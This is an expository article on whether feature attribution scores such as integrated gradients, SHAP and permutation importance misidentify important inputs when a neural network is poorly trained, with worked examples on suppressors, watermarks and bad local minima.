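# Whether feature attributions name the wrong inputs when a neural network has settled on a poor solution

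## Feature attributions and the claim about badly trained networks

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a trained machine-learning model's output for one input, such as a patient's record or an image. Each part of the input, called a feature, gets an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Sorting the features by the size of their scores produces a relevance ranking.

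People often use such rankings to learn about the world rather than about the model itself. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that used these techniques to relate health records to critical illness and to infer behaviour from smartphone use. The claim at issue is that if a neural network has settled on a poor solution during training, an attribution method may rank the wrong features highest even when it describes the network correctly.

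### Neural networks, training and error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it. Its building block is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define as

$$\nu(x)=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b).$$

The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $b$ (the bias) and applies a fixed function $\sigma$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Once the layout is fixed, the weights and biases, together written $\theta$, determine the function $f_\theta$.

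Training is the search for a good $\theta$. The modeller collects $n$ examples, each an input $x^{(k)}$ with its true answer $y^{(k)}$, and picks a loss $\ell$ that grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. For numerical answers the usual loss is the squared difference. The training error is the average loss over the examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),\,y^{(k)}\big).$$

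Gradient descent starts from an initial guess, normally a random one, and repeats the step

$$\theta_{t}=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the training error with respect to each weight and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step uses only the slope at the current position. The procedure can therefore halt at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a distant setting may be better, and it can also stall or run out of time elsewhere. The function that the network computes once training has stopped is the trained model, $\hat f$.

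A model with a low training error can still predict new cases badly, so modellers set some data aside and measure the held-out error there. Molnar and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data in which the target was $X_1^2+X_2-5X_1X_2$ plus noise. A linear regression, which cannot represent this function, had a high error on both training and held-out data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a low training error and a much higher held-out error, which indicates overfitting. A support vector machine had a low error on both.

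Held-out error estimates the expected error on a fresh case. The function with the lowest possible expected error, given the available inputs, is the best predictor, $f^*$. It may still make mistakes, because the inputs may not settle the answer. Excess risk is the expected error of $\hat f$ minus that of $f^*$, and a poor solution is any stopping point of training where the excess risk is substantial. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound the average excess risk by a sum of three terms:

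$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}$ arises because the architecture may contain no function as good as $f^*$. The statistical error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}}$ comes from having a finite sample. The optimization error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is the gap between the training error at which the algorithm stopped and the lowest training error the architecture allows. A network stuck at a poor solution has a large optimization error. In most real problems we can't measure the excess risk directly because, as Molnar and colleagues point out, the error of the best predictor is unknown. A held-out accuracy of 70% might be the best the available inputs allow, or it might be far below that.

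### Scores for a single prediction

Six of the commonly used attribution methods are local, meaning that they score the inputs for one prediction at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes nearly all of them in one notation. Its running example, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, is a convenient test case because the output is 1 but would be 0 if either feature were 0.

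The input gradient is the simplest:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient for feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to draw "saliency maps" of images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a bright pixel in such a map is one where "a small change would most change the prediction". Many users take the gradient's absolute value. In the product example, both features score 1.

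Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The score approximates how much feature $i$ adds to the output compared with setting that feature to zero. The approximation is exact for a linear model. For the product, the two features get scores of 1 each, which add up to 2 although the output is 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to plain gradients with a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise. Their alternative, integrated gradients, uses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image:

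$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial \hat f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integrated gradients score is the feature's distance from the baseline times the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the flat example the score is 1, as it should be, and in general the scores add up to $\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')$. For the product with baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets ½. With baseline $(1,0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a ranking from integrated gradients means little unless the baseline is known.

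Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The score is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this formula, with $v(S)=E[\hat f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they offer an approximation that treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown ones from a data sample. Computing the scores exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond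 about 20 features, so software usually approximates the scores. For the product, setting unknown features to zero gives each feature a Shapley value of ½.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from the output and works backwards. Its simplest rule is

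$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=b_j+\sum_k x_kw_{kj},$$

where $i$ runs over the units of one layer and $j$ over those of the layer above. The rule splits the relevance of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. In a network whose only activations are ReLUs, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, as Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note.

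Occlusion needs no gradients at all. For a feature or a patch of features $p$,

$$\phi_p(x)=\hat f(x)-\hat f(x\text{ with }p\text{ replaced by a reference value}).$$

The score is the drop in the output when a neutral value, such as a grey square in an image, replaces $p$. Setting either feature of the product to zero removes the entire output, so each scores 1.

### From single predictions to a ranking for a dataset

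Permutation importance scores a whole dataset, which makes it a global method. *Beyond development* (2024), a paper on machine learning in structural engineering, describes the procedure as randomly permuting one variable and measuring the accuracy lost. As a formula,

$$I_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\ell\big(\hat f(\tilde x^{(k)}),y^{(k)}\big)-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\ell\big(\hat f(x^{(k)}),y^{(k)}\big),$$

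where $\tilde x^{(k)}$ is case $k$ after the values of feature $i$ have changed places at random among the cases. The score is the rise in average error that the shuffling causes.

Local scores can also yield a global ranking. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), Passemiers, Folco and colleagues average the absolute values,

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|,$$

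and sort the features by the result. Without the absolute value, a feature that pushes some predictions up and others down could cancel itself out.

The ranking for one case cannot replace this average. In a linear model, the coefficient $\beta_i$ describes the general effect of feature $i$, while $\beta_ix_i$ is its contribution to one prediction. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out that a feature with a large coefficient therefore gets almost no score whenever its value is near zero.

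| Method | What the calculation uses | Scope | Scores for $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | trained model, one input | one prediction | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | trained model, one input | one prediction | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | trained model, one input, a baseline | one prediction | ½, ½ (zero baseline) |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | trained model, one input, a baseline or data sample | one prediction | ½, ½ (zero baseline) |
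| Layer-wise relevance propagation | trained model with its internal weights, one input | one prediction | depends on the network that computes the product |
| Occlusion | trained model, one input, a reference value | one prediction | 1, 1 (zero reference) |
| Permutation importance | trained model, a dataset with true answers | whole dataset | not applicable |

Averaged local scores and permutation importance measure different things and can disagree completely. Molnar and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them, and the model overfitted. Averaged SHAP scores identified the features the model used, whereas permutation importance on held-out data showed every feature to be irrelevant, because none helped predict new cases.

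### The argument in four steps

In the argument about badly trained networks, an attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the trained model does, however good or bad the model is.

1. An attribution method computes its scores from the trained model alone, or from that model and data.
2. Training can stop at a poor solution.
3. A poor solution may depend on different inputs from the best predictor.
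4. So a faithful ranking can name the wrong inputs.

The first step follows from the formulas, which all use $\hat f$ and never $f^*$. Sundararajan and colleagues also require a variable to score zero whenever the network's function does not depend on it. So if a trained network ignores a decisive feature, zero is the correct score for that feature. Permutation importance also gives such a feature a score of exactly zero. It uses the true answers, but only to measure the error of $\hat f$, and shuffling a feature that $\hat f$ ignores leaves every prediction unchanged.

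Steps two and three are claims about what can happen. The training error $L(\theta)$ is lower when predictions are more accurate, and it contains no term for which inputs produced them. Passemiers and colleagues remark that a deep network can in theory learn to ignore irrelevant features, but that this depends on the optimizer and the shape of the loss. The conclusion is likewise that rankings can go wrong, and it doesn't establish how often or by how much.

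Molnar and colleagues make a similar argument about models of every kind, writing that an interpretation "can only be as good as its underlying model". Passemiers and colleagues come nearest to the specific claim. They concede that in their own benchmark, Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, was not guaranteed to have reached the best solution. They also argue that if a model relies on irrelevant features, the attribution method will necessarily rate those features highly. They compare this to a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding the relevant features takes an accurate model, and an accurate model is easier to build with good prior knowledge of the data. However, the mechanism they describe in most detail is overfitting, in which a network with many inputs and too little restraint on its weights learns chance correlations. Overfitting belongs to the statistical error, not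 the optimization error. Their discussion therefore supports the broad claim that bad models give bad rankings more directly than the narrower claim about where training stops.

Genetics, one of the fields that Passemiers and colleagues mention, provides an ordinary example. Suppose a geneticist wants to know which genes matter in a disease. She trains a network on gene activity in 1,000 people, half of them ill, then computes integrated gradients for each person and averages the absolute scores. Two genes determine the illness in combination, though neither reveals much alone. A third gene is slightly more active in ill people, but adds no information once the activity of the other two is known. Early in training, the third gene offers the easiest way to lower the loss, and gradient descent settles before the network has learned the combination. On held-out patients, the network does a little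 better than guessing. The scores describe the network correctly, but the third gene ranks first and the two that matter rank somewhere among the hundreds below it, so the follow-up experiments start with the wrong gene.

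## What an attribution score can be wrong about

People read an attribution score as describing the trained model $\hat f$, the best predictor $f^*$, or the data-generating process. Under squared error, the best predictor is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, $f^*(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$. The data-generating process is whatever produces the inputs and outcomes in the world, including what causes what.

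Suppose a wheat harvest depends only on rainfall, and an agronomist trains a network on rainfall and on umbrella sales in the nearest town, which roughly follow the rain. Training stops at a poor solution that uses umbrella sales alone, so a faithful attribution method gives them all the credit and rainfall none. The scores are right about $\hat f$ but wrong about $f^*$, which needs only rainfall, and wrong about the process, because umbrella sales don't affect the harvest. Better training would correct this ranking. But if the agronomist had no rainfall records, $f^*$ would also use umbrella sales, and the ranking would be wrong about the cause of the harvest however well the network was trained.

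### Conclusions about a model and conclusions about nature

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that when an analyst fits any kind of model and draws conclusions from it, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the model emulates nature poorly, the conclusions may be wrong. Breiman called these statements truisms and complained that researchers ignored them. He mainly criticized the use of linear and logistic regressions, because researchers reported the coefficients as facts about the world without checking how well the model predicted.

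One of Breiman's examples is a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, had an error of 17.4% on held-out patients. Its largest standardized coefficients were for variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest had an error of 12.3%, and its permutation importance was highest for variables 12 and 17, which are highly correlated. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables.

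Breiman concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. The single-variable runs support him, because they show the predictive value of variable 12 without using any importance score. But the dataset is small, and nobody knows the correct ranking. In a reply printed with the article, Brad Efron asked in what sense any of these variables is "important". He and a colleague had repeated an earlier analysis on resampled patients, and variable 19 appeared about as often as variable 12 or 17. D. R. Cox, another respondent, said predictive success should not be the primary basis for choosing a model when the aim is to understand a process.

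The hepatitis case also differs from a network stuck at a poor solution because the optimizer was probably not at fault, since the training error of a logistic regression has no inferior local minima. One variable did better than 19, which suggests statistical error from fitting too many weights to so few patients. Breiman's argument applies whatever the cause of the poor fit. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that variable importance calculated from an inaccurate model need not reflect importance in the true process. Rudin recommends studying that process with methods that do not depend on a single model.

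### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values come in two versions, which compute $v(S)$ differently when features are correlated. The observational version uses the conditional expectation from the SHAP definition. The interventional version uses the approximation, which fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones.

Take two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and a model that uses only one of them, $\hat f(x)=x_1$. The interventional scores are $\phi_1=x_1$ and $\phi_2=0$. In the observational version, learning $x_2$ shifts the expected output to $\rho x_2$, because $x_2$ is informative about $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives

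$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac12\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\rho x_2.$$

Some researchers criticize the observational version because it gives a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. Others object to the interventional version because it evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version is right for a different purpose.

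Health-survey data from 25,535 people provide one example of the difference between interventional and observational scores. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, and its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs the model used.

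To study a case where the model itself matters, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the attribution score, then set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the other. The bank's decision depends on its model, so changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't help the applicant.

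One experiment tested how well attribution scores identify the inputs that matter in the world. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. However, interventional scores did about as well as the Lasso's observational scores when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

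"True to the data" has a narrower meaning than it may seem to, because both versions explain the trained model $\hat f$. The observational version takes the correlations among the inputs from the data, but it takes the link between inputs and target from the model. It can therefore credit a neglected feature only if that feature is statistically related to one the network uses. Suppose that in the two-feature calculation $x_2$ determines the target and the features are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$). Then $x_2$ scores zero in both versions. The observational version is therefore not a general remedy for a poor solution.

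### Whether a faithful score for a bad model is a mistake

On one view, an attribution score is correct if it names the inputs the model uses, even when the model is poor. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, distinguish understanding how a model behaves from understanding the unknown process behind the data, and their tests address only the model. In one test, they used a decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written a passage in a twelfth-century Bible. They kept the tree small, and it was only 60.38% accurate. They then applied LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, to a passage that the tree had wrongly assigned to copyist 7. They counted LIME as correct when its top-ranked features were those in the tree's own rules for copyist 7. An explanation that named the features of the true copyist's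 hand instead would not have shown why the tree made its mistake.

The same is true when people use attribution to debug a network. If umbrella sales get the highest score, the agronomist learns that the network needs retraining. A method that credited rainfall instead would hide the problem.

The opposing view starts from what users want. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) point out in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* that in scientific work the model is only a means to understanding the data-generating process. For example, a geneticist looking for disease genes gains little from an accurate account of a network that has learned the wrong genes.

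The two views are compatible about the score itself. They differ on whether a user can tell if a score reflects a fault in the network or a fact about the world, which depends on prior knowledge. The agronomist already knows that umbrellas don't make wheat grow, but the geneticist has no comparable knowledge, so a correct description of a bad network looks to her like a discovery. Attribution is therefore most useful for debugging when people already know roughly how the inputs should rank, and most likely to mislead them when they don't.

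### Bias, variance and estimation error

To measure how far a ranking is from the truth, one needs a definition of the correct importance. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues define it as the importance that a feature would have under $f^*$. In practice $f^*$ is unknown, but the definition works in simulations and in proofs. Write $I_i(\hat f)$ for the permutation importance of feature $i$ under the trained model, and imagine training the same kind of model many times on fresh data. The average squared error of the importance then splits into two parts:

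$$E\big[(I_i(\hat f)-I_i(f^*))^2\big]=\big(E[I_i(\hat f)]-I_i(f^*)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big[I_i(\hat f)\big].$$

The squared term on the right is the model bias, which measures how far the average importance over all these models is from the correct one. The variance measures how much the importance varies between trained models. Estimation error is a third source of error, because software computes $I_i$ from a limited number of cases and random shuffles. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) applies the same split to partial dependence plots, which chart the average prediction as one feature varies.

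Retraining reveals the error caused by a poor solution if different runs stop at different poor solutions, in which case the error is variance. But if every run settles on umbrella sales, the error is bias, and retraining reproduces the same wrong ranking.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the variance with data on 918 people, some with heart disease. They fitted a random forest, ranked the features, and refitted it 15 times on resampled data. The slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain ranked highest both in the single forest and in the average over the refits. Next came cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram in the single forest, but sex and a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise in the average. The confidence intervals included zero for all but two features. Refitting does not measure bias, which the researchers describe as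 difficult to test. Their intervals cover the average importance for that kind of model and may not contain the importance under $f^*$.

They also prove a result about the size of the error for a particular model. It holds for squared error and for conditional permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the case's other features. Ordinary shuffling can create a person two metres tall who weighs 4 kg, and the conditional form avoids this. With $X_{-i}$ for all the features except $i$,

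$$I_i(f^*)-I_i(\hat f)=2\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f^*\mid X_{-i})-\mathrm{Cov}(f^*,\hat f\mid X_{-i})\big].$$

If the trained model ignores feature $i$, the covariance is zero, and the model's importance falls short by the full correct value. If $f^*$ ignores the feature, both terms are zero, so the feature scores zero even if $\hat f$ relies on it heavily. In the wheat example, umbrella sales would score zero because redrawing them to fit the day's rainfall leaves the predictions as good as before. Rainfall would score zero too, because the network ignores it. The agronomist would get an empty ranking, which is a better warning than a clear but wrong one. The drawback is that software has to estimate which values are plausible from the same data, and Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues leave this added source of error out of their analysis.

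### When the best predictor uses an uninformative input

Measuring a ranking against $f^*$ assumes that $f^*$ uses the inputs people would want to hear about. This assumption can be false when the data contain a suppressor, an input that carries no information about the target on its own but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, which makes age a suppressor.

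Their simplest mathematical example has two inputs. The target $Y$ and the input $X_2$ are independent, and the other input is $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best predictor is then

$$f^*(X_1,X_2)=X_1+X_2=Y.$$

$f^*$ predicts $Y$ exactly and gives both inputs a weight of 1. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting from $X_2$ alone then gives a mean squared error of 1, the same as using no inputs. Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives ½, and using both gives 0. For a case with $Y=1$ and $X_2=2$, so that $X_1=-1$, the scores for $f^*$ are as follows.

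| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, interventional | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, observational | ¼ | ¾ |
| Permutation importance, whole dataset | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance, whole dataset | 2 | 1 |

Every method credits $X_2$, and several rank it first in this case. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and others as behaving the same way. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also reports this behaviour for partial dependence plots, in a related example where the dependence on the suppressor disappears only if the two inputs are uncorrelated.

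The scores are faithful, since the function $X_1+X_2$ depends on $X_2$, but readers can draw false conclusions from them. Changing $X_2$ in the world would not change $Y$. It would not change the prediction either, because $X_1$ would move by the same amount in the opposite direction. The example also complicates the third step of the argument about badly trained networks. A network that settled on $\hat f=\tfrac12X_1$ would have an excess risk of ½, yet its attributions would include only $X_1$, the one input associated with the target. That ranking omits an input that $f^*$ uses, but it reflects association with the target more accurately than the ranking from a perfect model does. Whether attributions name "the wrong inputs" therefore depends on which standard is used to judge them.

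Haufe and colleagues propose such a standard, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature with a significantly non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. They regard the property as necessary, though not sufficient, for using attributions to check models, make discoveries or choose interventions. Pattern, a method that relates the model's output to each input separately, passes in their examples. Here the output equals $Y$, which has a covariance of 1 with $X_1$ and 0 with $X_2$, so Pattern gives the suppressor, $X_2$, a score of zero.

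The statistical association property also has a drawback. Suppose that each of two genes is active in half the population, independently of the other, and that a disease occurs exactly when only one of them is active. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A method with the property could not credit either gene. Finding such combinations is one reason to use a neural network, so the property is suitable only for some purposes.

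This fits Haufe and colleagues' wider demand that researchers state what a correct attribution would be before they design a method. They want developers to establish what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and test methods by proof and on data where the right answer is known. They argue that faithfulness tests can't replace this, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a method that credits the suppressor scores well. They also warn that hasty debugging could lead a hospital to discard a sound model because age ranks high for a disease unrelated to age, when the model uses age only to correct for age differences.

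### Watermarks and lightness

In a well-known success for attribution as a debugging tool, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task of telling horses from cars, and the watermark was found to be more common in one class. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution methods highlight a watermark because the network has learned to use it.

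The researchers made three training sets from 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats carried a translucent watermark, so the mark helped to identify dogs. In the balanced set, half of each carried it, and in the third set, none did. The researchers then measured the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For networks trained on the confounded set, this was 92% on confounded test pictures but 79% on balanced ones, which confirmed that they had learned to use the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced set stayed at about 89% on every test set.

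The attributions barely reflected this difference. With five methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance when the mark was present and about the average when it was absent. This held for all three kinds of network. Depending on the method, the presence of the mark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while the type of training, confounded or balanced, explained 2% to 3%.

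In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and altered the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness when pictures were brighter, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. The fifth, deconvolution, a gradient-like method for image networks, responded to altered lightness only in the networks trained on confounded data. The researchers conclude that visually prominent features influence the scores more than anything the network has learned.

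That conclusion may be too strong. When the researchers reversed the colour coding of the watermarked pictures, so that dark pixels had high values, three of the methods mostly gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, a bright pixel tends to score higher by construction, because it lies further from the baseline. The score can still correctly describe $\hat f$ relative to black. The watermark also affected networks trained without it, whose performance fell from 90% on clean pictures to 87% on balanced ones. The study also used only one type of network and default settings for every method.

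Even on this more generous reading, the watermark result undercuts the common practice of using attribution maps to infer which features a network relies on. Confounded and balanced networks produced very similar maps that highlighted the watermark, but only the confounded networks relied on it to recognize dogs.

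## Where training can stop short of the best solution

The argument about badly trained networks assumes that training can stop at a poor solution, one with substantial excess risk. Under squared error, the excess risk equals $E[(\hat f(X)-f^*(X))^2]$, the average squared gap between the trained model's predictions and the best predictor's. A network with high excess risk therefore computes a noticeably different function from the best predictor. Training can stop at such a solution for several reasons, including local minima.

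### Kinds of stopping point

Take a network with one input and two weights, $\hat f(x)=abx$, and the target $y=x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Half the mean squared error is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2.$$

At $a=b=0$ both slopes are zero, so gradient descent can't leave that point, even though raising both weights together would lower the loss. A point like this, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some direction, is called a saddle point. Gradient descent rarely lands exactly on one, but the slopes nearby are so small that training can spend a long time on a plateau, where the loss stays almost constant.

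A local minimum is strict if every small change raises the loss, and flat if some small changes leave it the same. In the example, all points with $ab=1$ are flat minima, because doubling $a$ and halving $b$ gives the same function. They are also global minima, so no other solution has a lower loss. A local minimum is bad if its loss is higher than the lowest the network could reach.

Training can also end badly for other reasons. It may run out of time or money while the loss is still falling. A network that is too small underfits, because none of its weight settings comes close to the best predictor. Overfitting, which is part of the statistical error, can also lead to a poor result.

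| Stopping point | Training loss | Held-out loss | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad local minimum, strict or flat | levels off above the lowest value the network could reach | levels off too | a new random start or a wider network |
| Saddle point or plateau | flat for a long time, then drops | flat, then usually drops | more training |
| Run stopped early | still falling | still falling | more training |
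| Underfitting | levels off high from every start | levels off at a similar height | a larger network |
| Overfitting | keeps falling, often close to zero | stops falling or rises | more data, or tighter limits on the weights |

Underfitting belongs to the approximation error, and the first three rows to the optimization error.

A plateau and a bad local minimum look the same on a loss curve until the loss drops. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes long channels that are easy to mistake for flat local minima. Along these channels, the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions. Small networks often reached them from ordinary random starts, and their losses there were similar to those at ordinary local minima.

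### Theorems on local minima

Linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, have no bad local minima under mild conditions. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for squared error and any number of layers of any width. The theorem requires no more outputs than inputs, full rank for $XX^T$ and $XY^T$, and distinct eigenvalues for $YX^T(XX^T)^{-1}XY^T$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $Y$ is the matrix of targets. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, dropped the conditions on the data and allowed any convex, differentiable loss, but required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. They also constructed a non-differentiable loss for which the result fails.

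Saddle points remain in both cases. Kawaguchi showed that with two or more hidden layers, some are so flat that the second derivatives of the loss show no downhill direction. More basically, a linear network can compute only linear functions, so even its global minimum is a poor solution if the target is $x_1x_2$.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that the set of active neurons does not depend on the input, an assumption the paper itself describes as unrealistic. Without it, the result fails for almost any dataset. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, considered networks with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU neurons, one output and squared error. They required only that the training inputs are all different and that no linear function fits the data perfectly. Their construction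 starts from the least-squares regression $\beta\cdot x+\beta_0$ and sets the network to

$$\hat f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta\cdot x+\beta_0+c)-c,$$

with $c$ large enough to keep the neuron active on every training example. The other neurons are also active but have output weights of zero. After any small change to the weights, all neurons are still active, so the network is still linear on the training data and can't do better than least squares. A larger change can do better, which makes the point a bad local minimum. It is a flat one, because rescaling the weights gives infinitely many others.

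Attributions computed at such a minimum could be seriously misleading. If the target is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, linear regression on a large sample gives both inputs weights near zero, and so would a network stuck at such a minimum. However, the theorem proves only that these minima exist, not how often gradient descent reaches them, and a random start normally leaves many neurons inactive on some of the examples.

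Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training gets stuck. Their target was a sum of $k$ ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors and normally distributed inputs. They trained a network of the same form, so a perfect solution existed. They minimized the expected error instead of the error on a sample, so overfitting was impossible and any remaining loss was half the excess risk, by their definition of the loss. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each size and used a computer-assisted proof to confirm that the stopping points lay next to strict local minima. Training got stuck in 0.3% of runs with 6 neurons, 35% with 10 and 94% with 20.

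These solutions were not very poor, though. With 20 neurons, the average loss at the local minima was 0.033, whereas always predicting the target's average would give a loss of about 3.4, so the stuck networks had captured about 99% of the variation in the target. The effect on attributions can also be small. The target for the six-neuron network treats six inputs alike, with an average slope of 0.5 for each. At the local minimum that Safran and Shamir print, the average slopes are 0.47 for one input and just over 0.50 for the others. A ranking by average slope would narrowly put one input last when all six should tie.

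### Wide networks and large models

Extra neurons remove many of these bad local minima. When Safran and Shamir trained 20 neurons on a target with 19, 49% of runs got stuck, but with two or more extra neurons they found no bad local minima at the sizes they tried. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several families of bad minima into saddle points, because the new weights add directions in which the loss decreases.

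*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studied the same problem with 17 target neurons and 10,000 random starts. Training reached the global minimum in 13% of runs with 17 trained neurons, 59% with 18 and 99.6% with 19. In a separate comparison of optimizers, plain gradient descent reached it in only 77.5% of runs with 19, which makes the size of the benefit less certain. Failed runs ended at a few distinct loss levels, depending on how many neurons pointed away from the target's directions. Adding one neuron eliminated the minima with a single reversed neuron, but some minima with two or more remained.

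Martinelli and colleagues report that the loss of an extremely wide network has no bad minima under general conditions. ReLU networks with one hidden layer are a partial exception. Yun and colleagues report that these networks have no strict bad minima when they have as many neurons as training examples, but that the flat bad minima they constructed exist at any width.

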